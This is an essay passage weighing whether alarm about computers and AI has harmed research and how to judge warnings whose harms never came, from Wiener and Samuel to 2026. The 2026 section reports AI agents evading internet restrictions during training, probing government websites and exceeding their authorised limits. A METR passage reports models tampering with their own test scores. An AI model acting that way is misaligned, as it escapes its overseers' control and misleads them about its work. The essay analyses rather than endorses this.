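The debate faded in the late 1960s. An article in The American Interest argues that this was bad timing, because automation began to hurt American industry badly only after the 1973–74 recession, when hardly anyone was discussing it. Workers with middling skills lost ground, while pay rose faster at the top and the bottom. The fear returned in the 2010s, when a University of Oxford study estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation. When the article was written, around early 2020, it put unemployment at 3.6 per cent.

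In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, an update of their research on AI and employment. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Michael expected this kind of effect, in which employers stop hiring beginners well before they dismiss anyone. The national unemployment rate would hardly show such an effect.

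A gap like this is structural, because it concerns which workers employers want. It can exist when total employment is healthy, so a low unemployment rate does not refute it, and the gap does not show that mass unemployment is coming. Weak demand could also hurt young people, who are near the back of the Commission's queue. But weak demand alone would probably hurt beginners in most kinds of work, including jobs that AI can't do.

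Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. Beginners learn a good deal by sitting near experienced colleagues, so employers with remote staff may prefer to hire people who already know the work. That would reduce the number of jobs for young people in much the same occupations, even if computers had taken over none of their tasks. One can separate the two explanations roughly as Solow did, by looking at where the losses fall. If young people are losing jobs only in work that can be done from home, remote work is the more likely cause. If they are also losing jobs in exposed occupations that require them to be on site, AI is probably part of the cause.

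## Does alarm hold back or misdirect research?

Samuel never explained how alarm about computers harms science. It might turn customers, voters or officials against a line of research, and they might stop paying for it. Public worry might also lead researchers to waste years on badly framed questions. Or dramatic talk of future dangers might draw attention and money away from present harms, a common complaint about AI warnings today.

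### Armer and the climate of 1960

Paul Armer ran the computing department of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up after the war. In 1960, the year of Samuel's reply to Wiener, he wrote "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence. The paper describes the negative attitudes he had come across. Some people ruled out thinking machines by definition, by using the word "thinking" only for what humans do. Some compared computers with the greatest human minds, as though anything less did not count. Others said that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do.

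Armer replied that intelligence is a matter of degree, so one can ask how intelligent a machine is without claiming that it equals a person. He also compared thinking machines to aircraft, which fly although they don't work like birds. Samuel liked this comparison too, and recalled in a 1983 talk that his 1962 survey of the field had a section called "Bird-Watching", on programs that copied the way people solve problems, and another called "Back to Aerodynamics", on programs that did not.

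Most of these attitudes express disbelief rather than alarm. Someone sure that machines can't think has little reason to fear them, but may well refuse to fund research on them. Armer was also trying to overcome an attitude very close to the one Samuel defended in *Science* the same year. If people believed that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in, they would be less frightened of learning programs but also less interested in them.

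Armer shows that a well-placed specialist thought the climate was bad, but not that any project lost money because of it. His own employer, RAND, was fairly well funded. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, reports that the Air Force paid through RAND for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist. This program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw proved theorems in logic, and many people regard it as the first successful AI program.

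### Why IBM lost interest

The best-known case of alarm holding back research is IBM's. The Four Hundred (2014), a newsletter about IBM computers, tells a lively version of the story. Nathaniel Rochester, who designed the IBM 701, attended the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. He came back with exciting news that terrified IBM's customers. The workshop had supposedly announced that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do".

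That prediction doesn't fit the story. Simon made it, in almost the same words, in a book published in 1965, so it can't have frightened anyone in 1956.

Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI gives a more careful version of the claim that alarm held back research. IBM's programs for checkers, chess and geometry got a good deal of publicity. Shareholders asked Thomas J. Watson Jr., the company's president, why he was spending research money on "frivolous matters", and IBM's marketing staff noticed that customers feared "electronic brains". An internal report of about 1960 recommended ending broad support for AI. The company did so, and its salesmen began telling customers that computers can only do what they are told.

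The internal report is the part with the best evidence. The National Research Council confirms that the report took "a strong position against broad support for AI" and that IBM's interest had cooled, although work on checkers and chess continued. The Council doesn't give IBM's reasons, but its AI chapter is based mostly on published accounts and interviews, so it could have missed an internal reason that nobody had written about.

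If the shareholders did complain that the research was frivolous, they thought it was a waste of money, not that it was dangerous. They had also been pleased with it not long before. The University of Alberta quotes an account in which Watson had Samuel's checkers program shown to the shareholders and correctly predicted that the share price would rise. They may have changed their minds by 1960, but they evidently didn't object to a learning machine in itself.

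The customers' fear is a more plausible case of alarm. IBM sold computers to managers, and a manager who thought the machine might someday do his job had a reason not to order one. IBM could protect its sales by playing down what computers might do, which was easier if it wasn't doing the research itself. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it is a guess, and IBM may have had other motives.

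IBM could have lost interest in AI without any pressure from frightened customers, because it had never much liked this kind of work. Samuel, whose checkers program was the company's most famous learning program, recalled having to do much of his programming in his own time. He added learning partly to give the program "a certain amount of respectability", though learning was what Wiener found most worrying. He got computer time because the program could run continuously for as long as the engineers wanted, which made it a good test of new machines. Later he could use the test floor from 11 at night until 7 in the morning, and once had four IBM 704s running learning experiments for most of a night.

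Even if customers did frighten IBM away from AI, the field as a whole lost little. The Dartmouth workshop began with a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for information processing, which the National Research Council credits with turning AI from a collection of small projects into a large field. A single ARPA programme at MIT soon had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, roughly $770,000, which is about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

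This was also when the public was most worried about automation. Michael's report on cybernation came out in 1962, and the Triple Revolution statement in 1964. The alarm did not stop the boom in AI research, but this is weak evidence about how alarm affects research that depends on customers or donations, because ARPA had little need to please the public. ARPA's first head of information processing, J. C. R. Licklider, thought AI was a key to better military command and control, which was close to the use that had worried Wiener most.

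When AI lost funding, the reason was usually disappointment with its results. The British government ended support for AI at most universities after a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who complained that the field had not produced what its researchers had promised. The National Research Council notes that early researchers' bold visions grew into excessive claims as they reached the public. Forecasts like Simon's could frighten people when they were made and disappoint them when they failed, but there is clearer evidence that the disappointment did damage.

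Samuel didn't blame alarm either when he had the chance. In the 1983 talk he asked why researchers had neglected machine learning, which he considered the central problem of AI. He gave five reasons:

1. Graduate students choose topics that will earn a degree quickly, and their teachers are too busy for long projects.
2. Sponsors want quick results.
3. Companies prefer practical "knowledge engineering" and hire away the best researchers.
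4. University researchers also drift from research into applications.
5. The field has fads, which lead people to duplicate one another's work and neglect other problems.

He spoke two years after accusing Wiener's followers of harming science. His subject was learning research, not AI in general, so the omission isn't a retraction. But this was the field he knew best and the one Wiener had warned about, so he would presumably have noticed if alarm had set it back.

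### The quarrel over Weizenbaum's book

Joseph Weizenbaum became a critic of AI after the success of his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966. ELIZA could carry on a limited conversation in the manner of a psychotherapist by looking for certain words and giving stock replies. If someone mentioned their mother, it asked to hear more about their family. If nothing matched, it could go back to an earlier remark containing the word "my" and ask whether that had something to do with the matter. *Computers and the Nature of Man* (Grabiner, 1986) describes how shocked Weizenbaum was when people believed that the program understood them and suggested using such programs for cheap therapy on a large scale.

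Weizenbaum responded in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that some things should not be built even if they can be. He found some projects simply disgusting, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. He objected to putting a computer in place of a person where the work requires respect, understanding or love, which ruled out computer psychotherapists and computer judges. He also opposed applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless they met a pressing human need that nothing else could meet. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he suspected would mainly make it easier for governments to monitor telephone calls.

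This directly challenged other people's research, so it tests Samuel's charge better than most of what Wiener wrote. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book in "An Unreasonable Book", calling it moralistic and incoherent. He particularly feared the idea that researchers should avoid work that might lead to an "obscene" picture of humanity. He thought the word was so vague that activists and officials could use it against any research they disliked.

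Benjamin Kuipers, a younger AI researcher, was less hostile. He thought Weizenbaum had raised some important concerns, but wrote that Weizenbaum's harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against people in the field distracted readers from the more valuable abstract points.

Kuipers had a reasonable argument. In an essay on compulsive programmers, which he reused in the book, Weizenbaum (1975) described a man with fantasies of being all-powerful. He compared the man to a compulsive gambler and called him "the proverbial mad scientist". He wrote that he saw no discontinuity between this man's pathological motives and those of "the modern scientist and technologist generally". He allowed for some exceptions, but an AI researcher who read this could reasonably feel insulted.

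McCarthy's fear of officials has a weaker basis in the book. Weizenbaum appealed to the conscience of individual scientists and did not propose a law or a licensing board. As Grabiner points out, he accepted the value of science, including computer science. He also defended philosophy, literature and emotion as other ways of knowing about people. His critics often mistook him for a romantic opponent of all technology, and some answered him with general defences of technology that did not address his main argument. But McCarthy could still say that moral condemnation can later turn into rules, whatever its author intended.

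Weizenbaum had singled out speech recognition, so it is the obvious place to look for damage. ARPA ended its main programme on the subject at about the time his book appeared. People disagreed about why, and the National Research Council records several of their explanations, none of which involves Weizenbaum. Licklider said that the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Other observers thought that ARPA had set short-term goals for a field that was not ready for them. Samuel agreed; he had objected to ARPA's five-year schedule at the start and thought the work needed ten years.

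Speech research continued elsewhere. IBM had lost interest in AI around 1960, but its speech group went on to make major contributions with statistical methods. So Weizenbaum doesn't seem to have stopped even the project he most wanted people to question. He may have put some students off the field, though that would be very hard to detect. The damage that can be documented was to Weizenbaum himself, whose book provoked attacks on his competence as a scientist.

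### Studies that start again with each device

Alarm can also misdirect research by attracting funding to it. The psychologist Amy Orben makes this argument about radio, television and social media in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). The paper begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940, so parents' worry was understandable. Hardly anyone worries about children listening to the radio now, but researchers have since asked almost the same questions about comic books, television, video games and smartphones.

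Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, usually because children are spending a lot of time on it. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look good, and leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists, who have no theory to carry over from the last technology, start with the crude question of whether the new one harms children in general. Over the years they move on to better questions about which children, what content and what reasons for use matter. But by then a newer technology has appeared, and the worry and research begin again.

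The research does seem to repeat itself. In 1933 a group of studies already examined how the effects of films depended on a child's age, sex, experience and predispositions, and in 1941 another researcher asked how age affected children's response to radio. Later researchers repeated the same sequence for television. Politicians also did not always use the results. A US task force called television violence a major contributor to violence in American society, although an important British study had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

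Orben argues that the cycle delays the policies people need, because good evidence arrives only after a technology is widespread. She quotes David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time we can see a technology's harmful effects, the technology has become difficult and expensive to control. If he is right, waiting for good evidence before acting is also risky.

Like Samuel, Orben is complaining about alarm's effect on science, but the harm is different. Panics bring researchers funding and prestige, which Orben thinks the field then uses inefficiently. It is hard to know how much of the waste is due to the panic. Without a worried public, researchers might have produced the same evidence with less money, or hardly any evidence at all. A field without a theory would probably repeat its work even if there were no panic.

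The dispute over automation and jobs only partly fits her pattern. The fear returned in the 2010s as though nobody had discussed it before. But the economists of the 1960s had a theory that did not depend on any particular machine, and the national commission on automation reported within two years, fast enough to be useful. The commission's arithmetic applies equally well to AI and automatic elevators.

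Orben also notes that some people argue technology panics help politicians avoid harder subjects, such as racial justice, economic opportunity and the quality of schools. Critics of AI warnings make a very similar argument.

### The distraction claim

The distraction claim is that talk about distant or extreme dangers draws attention and resources away from present ones. It predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts complained about the usual stories about AI. One, from the arts and humanities, said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

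The best-known example of this argument is a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A few weeks earlier, leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of risk, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It also quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who said that people worried about AI obsessed over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others.

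The critics had in mind harms such as biased algorithms, false information and fake pornographic images of real people. These harms are real, but worrying about something else doesn't necessarily make people neglect them. A person who hears that AI might someday kill everyone could easily become more suspicious of AI in general. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the website LessWrong, argues that this is what usually happens, but concedes that one worry sometimes crowds out another.

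Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, and the opening text of their articles, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's immediate harms, another read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the ratings. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how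 likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should fall.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
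| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a change seriously if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upward because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, some values would fall below 0.05 by luck.

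The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but mostly left their concern about immediate harms unchanged or slightly higher. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated immediate harms as less serious by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but of these results it gives the distraction claim the most support.

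The larger third experiment did not find the fall again. A range calculated from its published figures runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the participants in the second experiment were British and the third had none, so the effect may still differ between the two countries.

Participants were also more worried about immediate harms from the start. They thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. That fits with Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI on the public and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They found that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and policy groups, so they were looking for messages that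 would succeed, not testing whether one worry displaces another. But if warnings of extinction affect the public so little, they can't be distracting it very much.

### What opinion surveys can't settle

The experiments measured opinion shortly after people had read five headlines, so they don't show the effect of reading such headlines every week for years. More importantly, participants could give every danger the top rating, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two kinds of research. Legislators' time and space on newspapers' front pages are also limited. The evidence supports little more than Hoes's conclusion, quoted by the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

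It is still unclear whether warnings about extinction take money away from research on bias or unemployment. To find out, one would have to check whether funders who support work on both present and distant harms gave less to the first when they gave more to the second. Growth in research on distant dangers would not be enough evidence, because much of the money comes from donors who care about those dangers in particular. In early 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. Without that worry, it might have spent the money on malaria rather than on bias or unemployment.

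Warnings have also led to research that is useful to people who don't share the alarm. METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the attack on Hugging Face, exist largely because their founders feared losing control of advanced AI. METR's findings about models that cheat on tests concern systems that people were already using. A model that tampers with its own score is a nuisance to an ordinary software company, even if no later model ever threatens anyone's life. The distraction claim is therefore weaker when the same experiment bears on both kinds of research than when the two have little in common, as with research on extinction and on fake pornography.

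### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the two leading American AI companies stopped some of their own work. If alarm was the reason, this would be the most direct way for it to hold back research. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

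OpenAI went further in September. It said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India (2026) attributed the decision to an agent that had got around restrictions on internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press (2026) linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer.

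Both reports describe incidents, though they differ about which one mattered. The companies stopped because their own models had broken into other organisations' systems or got past controls, not because a critic had frightened the public. The timing supports this, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his widely discussed call to slow AI development on 12 September, after the August pauses. Earlier warnings may still have had some influence, because a company unaware of the danger might have treated a break-in as an ordinary bug and carried on.

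The August pause doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI much. The company began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September, less than a week after the hold on its largest training run ended. The September pause was broader and had no fixed end, so it could cause a much longer delay. Reuters (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a later version after that version failed, in internal tests, to stay reliably within its authorised limits.

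Alarm also holds back some safety research. Anthropic's halted evaluations were meant to find out what its models could do in an attack, and OpenAI's September pause covered testing as well as training. Researchers can still study old records and weaker models in the meantime, but they can't easily check a new safeguard on a powerful model without running the model.

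## What use is a warning if the harm does not come?

Samuel himself suggested that warnings may have prevented the harm. Looking back at three of Wiener's papers in *Comments on 53i, 53j, and 54c*, he wrote that some of Wiener's concerns had been unnecessary, "or perhaps it was his timely warnings that saved us".

Samuel was conceding less than his words suggest. He was commenting on "Automatic Factories—Fact and Fiction", a 1954 newspaper article that Wiener wrote with Donald Campbell. In it Wiener distinguished slow progress toward an automated society, which he thought desirable, from the quick fix that many people imagined. He warned that every new invention goes through a speculative period in which bubbles form and burst. So Samuel had in mind hasty investment and economic disruption, not machines that escape control, and he did not extend the concession to the 1960 *Science* article.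 He added that some bubbles had come anyway and that others might still burst.

But the difficulty he noticed applies to warnings in general. When a harm doesn't come, either the warning was mistaken or people heeded it, and it can be hard to tell which.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in a 1936 paper on the unintended consequences of people's actions that a public prediction about society may change how people act. Astronomers, by contrast, can predict the return of a comet without affecting it. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and Merton thought that socialists who spread this prediction had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described.

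Merton is better known for the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. They think they were right, because they don't see that they caused the failure. People can make a similar mistake about a self-defeating warning, one that leads them to prevent the harm it predicted. They take precautions, the harm doesn't come, and they decide that the precautions were a waste of money.

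A defender of a failed forecast could argue that the warning prevented the harm, but would have to show that someone heard it and acted differently because of it, and that the change was large enough to stop the harm. Wiener did try to get people to listen.

### Wiener and the unions

Wiener thought automation would come even if he stayed silent. In the passage from *Cybernetics* that Radical Notes reprints, he wrote that the new techniques "belong to the age", and that if responsible scientists suppressed their work, they would only leave its development to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He thought the best they could do was make sure a large public understood where the work was heading, and keep their own research in fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. In 1947 he called the hope that the good would outweigh the harm "a very slight hope".

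Wiener took a different view of weapons. Adamson, in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, quotes a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947, in which Wiener argued that anyone who spreads information about a weapon makes it practically certain that somebody will use it. A scientist was therefore responsible for whom he told. The two positions are consistent if secrecy can delay a weapon but not an automatic factory, which was roughly what Wiener believed. He thought any competent engineer could work out how to build such a factory.

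He most wanted to reach workers, so he went to the unions. One or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of industrial unions, listened sympathetically but could not take the matter further. He also warned a leader of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation. Adamson says the union basically ignored him and that his prediction was right.

His most serious attempt was a letter of 13 August 1949 to Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. A leading industrial company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls. He knew how the company could do this. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from instruments such as photoelectric cells and thermometers and drive the machinery, while sensors reported back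 what the machinery had done. The system could be mass-produced and would lead to a car assembly line without employees. He guessed that a crisis would arrive in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace the workers it lost to the army.

Wiener turned the company down, but he told Reuther that his refusal would achieve little because other people would soon have the same idea. He therefore suggested that the union either get ahead of the corporations by helping to make the machines, with the profits going to an organisation that worked for labour, or try to suppress the idea completely. He would support either policy without pay. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would have to look for an unusually honest company, and he said he didn't know of one that was also strong enough. He did not want to contribute to "selling labor down the river".

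Wiener's letter to Reuther led to further correspondence. SNAC's catalogue entry for the *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952* lists a folder of letters between them covering those four years. In 1955 Reuther's union bargained with General Motors for a new contract covering 325,000 production workers, and threatened to strike unless it got some form of guaranteed annual wage. *Economic Changes from Automation* (1955), published in Computers and Automation, treated the demand as a response to automation. A guaranteed wage is the kind of precaution that might have softened the crisis Wiener foresaw. But neither source connects the demand to his letter, and car workers could see for themselves that machines could replace people.

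In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), the journalist Doug Hill writes that Wiener's refusal of military and corporate work badly damaged his career, income and reputation. The historian Steve Heims spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. They typically answered that he was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and that they couldn't take him seriously outside his own subject. Their answers weaken the case that his warnings prevented much harm, at least through their influence on his colleagues.

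### How little a good outcome proves

A warning is hard to judge by what happens next. Suppose a harm has a 30 per cent chance of happening if nobody gives a warning, and a warning would prevent half of the cases. Out of 100 such situations, the harm would not have come in 70 even without a warning. In another 15 the warning prevents it, and in the last 15 it comes anyway. So no harm follows in 85 cases, and the warning is the reason in 15 of those, or about 18 per cent.

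If a warning correctly puts the chance of harm at 15%, no harm will follow in about 85 cases out of 100. A critic who calls the warning mistaken whenever no harm follows will be wrong in all of those cases.

Nor does a good outcome tell us much about whether the danger was real. Imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that the danger is as described or that there is no danger at all. If it is real, no harm follows 85 per cent of the time, and if there is none, no harm always follows. When nothing happens, her confidence that the danger was real should fall only from 50 to 46 per cent:

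(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.46

This doesn't protect every failed forecast. Suppose the warning had put the chance of harm at 90 per cent and nobody had acted on it. If the warning was right, there was only a 10 per cent chance that no harm would follow, so when none does, the same observer's confidence in the warning should fall from 50 to about 9 per cent. Wiener's forecast of unemployment was closer to this kind. He told Reuther that a critical situation was "bound to arise", so its absence counts heavily against him unless someone can show that precautions prevented it.

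### When a warning is worth making

We can't judge a warning fairly by its outcome, but we can ask whether it was a good bet when it was made. Let p be the chance of harm without the warning, e the share of cases the warning would prevent, L the loss if the harm happens, and C the cost of the precautions and the needless fear. The warning is worth making if

p × e × L > C.

In the example above, with a possible loss of $1 billion, the warning saves 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $150 million on average. If precautions and fear cost $100 million, the warning is worth making. Small changes in the numbers can reverse that conclusion, as these invented cases show.

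| Chance of harm | Share prevented | Loss if it happens | Average loss averted | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | $1 billion | $150 million | Yes |
| 30% | 20% | $1 billion | $60 million | No |
| 10% | 50% | $1 billion | $50 million | No |
| 1% | 50% | $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| 1% | 50% | $30 billion | $150 million | Yes |

If the warning would prevent the harm in half of cases and the loss would be $1 billion, it breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of harm. A much smaller chance can justify the warning if the loss is large enough. Wiener thought automation was increasing the possible losses. In a sentence from *God and Golem, Inc.* that Hill quotes, he wrote that the "penalties for errors of foresight" were already great and would increase enormously.

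How much a useless warning wastes depends on how people respond. If everyone ignores it, nobody spends anything on precautions, so little is lost. Much more is wasted when people believe the warning and act on it in ways that don't help.

The rule is least useful for the most extreme dangers. If the loss is the end of civilisation, someone can set L so high that any chance above zero justifies almost any precaution. But an opponent can do the same by imagining an equally vast benefit that the precaution might prevent, such as a cure for every disease. The formula can't settle that argument. It would help to have evidence that the danger is more than barely possible and that the proposed precaution would reduce it.

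### The year 2000

The best-known test of this question is the computer fault that people expected at the turn of the century. Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 many programs would treat the year as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and government offices might fail. Companies and governments spent years checking and repairing their software, and the US Commerce Department estimated the cost to the United States at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm.

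The Y2K warning had a basis, and people acted on it. Programmers found the faulty dates and changed them. At least one program that was not repaired caused serious errors. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome.

It is much harder to say whether people needed to spend so much. Critics pointed out that Italy and Russia had done far less and also had little trouble. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers, could use software that others had already repaired, and could often fix programs after they failed. Both sides have a point, and comparing countries can't settle how many failures the repairs prevented, though most warnings don't offer even that much evidence.

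We can still apply the rule to each precaution separately instead of judging them all together. Repairing a bank's payment system was almost certainly worth the money, because a failure would have been costly and the repair was known to work. Paying a consultant to inspect every device with a clock in it may not have been. The warning could have been well worth making even if people wasted a good part of the $100 billion.

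### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

A false alarm might also do damage later, if people stop believing warnings. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because there are many of them and about three-quarters are false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

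False alarms seem to affect how people respond to hurricanes less than how they respond to tornadoes. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, after evacuation orders that had turned out unnecessary for many of them. The earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they left the next time. This may be because people have days to look at forecasts and make up their own minds before a hurricane, but only minutes to decide whether to trust the siren before a tornado.

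So the objection is a good one for some warnings, and the lost trust belongs in C, the cost side of the rule. The objection applies less clearly to warnings about computers. The forecasts of mass unemployment in the 1950s and 1960s failed, but people still took similar forecasts seriously in the 2010s. The danger of losing trust is probably greater over a few years, when the same officials hear the same experts.

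Experts often give no odds or dates with their warnings. If they did, people could more easily tell a reasonable warning that didn't come true from a bad one. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined the accuracy of past forecasts covering ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge.

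### Wiener's record as a forecaster

Wiener was more precise than most. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he repeated the estimate he had given Reuther, that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into full use. Violent political change or another great war, he wrote, could bring in the automatic age in under five years. He admitted that the dates depended on economics, "on which I am not an expert", but he called it "perfectly clear" that the result would be unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s.

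That did not happen, and the harshest verdict on Wiener's concerns about automation comes from people who share many of his other fears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, asked Jonah Sinick to study historical cases to learn how well anyone can plan for events decades away. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) summarises his findings. Sinick thought that Wiener's concerns looked naive, and that Wiener could probably have made better predictions with better methods, even at the time. MIRI published after only a few cases and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions.

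In his case study, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Sinick argued that Wiener had trusted one argument that seemed strong, that employers would dismiss people once machines could do their jobs, and had not asked why economists disagreed. Sinick borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour produce ten of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, some people can move to making buns, and the same 30 units produce 15 of each with everyone still employed.

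The example assumes that workers can move and that people can afford the extra food. Economists in the 1960s disagreed about both points, so the example shows only that automation can happen without causing lasting unemployment.

Among the objections from Sinick's readers was that events had not refuted Wiener, because he was writing about machines that devalue the human brain, and so far machines had mostly devalued human limbs. The reader who said this also couldn't find any place where Wiener gave a time scale. But Wiener gave one to Reuther and again in 1954, and his timing was wrong both times, even if he arguably misjudged the engineering rather than the economics.

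Another reader thought the unemployment rate was the wrong measure, because the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5 to 70 per cent since 1950. Sinick replied that there were more students, that men lived longer after retiring, and that women's participation had risen by about 25 percentage points. This is a good answer for the labour force as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that machines pushed some of those men out.

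MIRI also passed on Sinick's impression that Wiener "doesn't seem to have updated much" when new evidence arrived. That criticism was unfair. In the 1954 book, Wiener reported that he had been to two large meetings with business managers, was delighted that many of them were aware of the social dangers, and was no longer as pessimistic as when the first edition came out. Sinick himself later told a reader that he did not necessarily stand by the remark. Still, Wiener had not changed his mind about the effect of machines on employment, and he kept his forecast of a depression just above the passage about managers. By the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of "have risen well above the horizon".

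Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman defended his forecast in a 2014 talk, printed in Technology and Society as *Reintroducing Wiener*. They acknowledged that people had thought it overblown at the time, but cited two MIT researchers who believed that technology had begun to destroy jobs faster than it created them, and suggested that "maybe Norbert wasn't so far off after all". This defence now looks weak, since American unemployment was below 4 per cent a few years later. A fairer defence is that many people ended up in worse jobs. The IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) observed that service jobs had largely replaced lost manufacturing jobs in the United States, but usually at lower wages.

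Wiener's warning probably isn't why the depression he foresaw never came. The tax cut and the war that raised demand in the 1960s were not responses to him. Public worry did lead to a national commission on automation, but it reported too late to have made the difference. On jobs, at least, the first half of Samuel's sentence looks better than the second.

The MIRI study offers some comfort to people who give warnings. Sinick expected *The Limits to Growth*, a famous 1972 book on population and resources, to be full of failed prophecies of doom. When he read it, he found a careful argument that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. Many of its critics and defenders had seriously misrepresented it, and people can easily remember a conditional warning like this one as an unconditional prediction.

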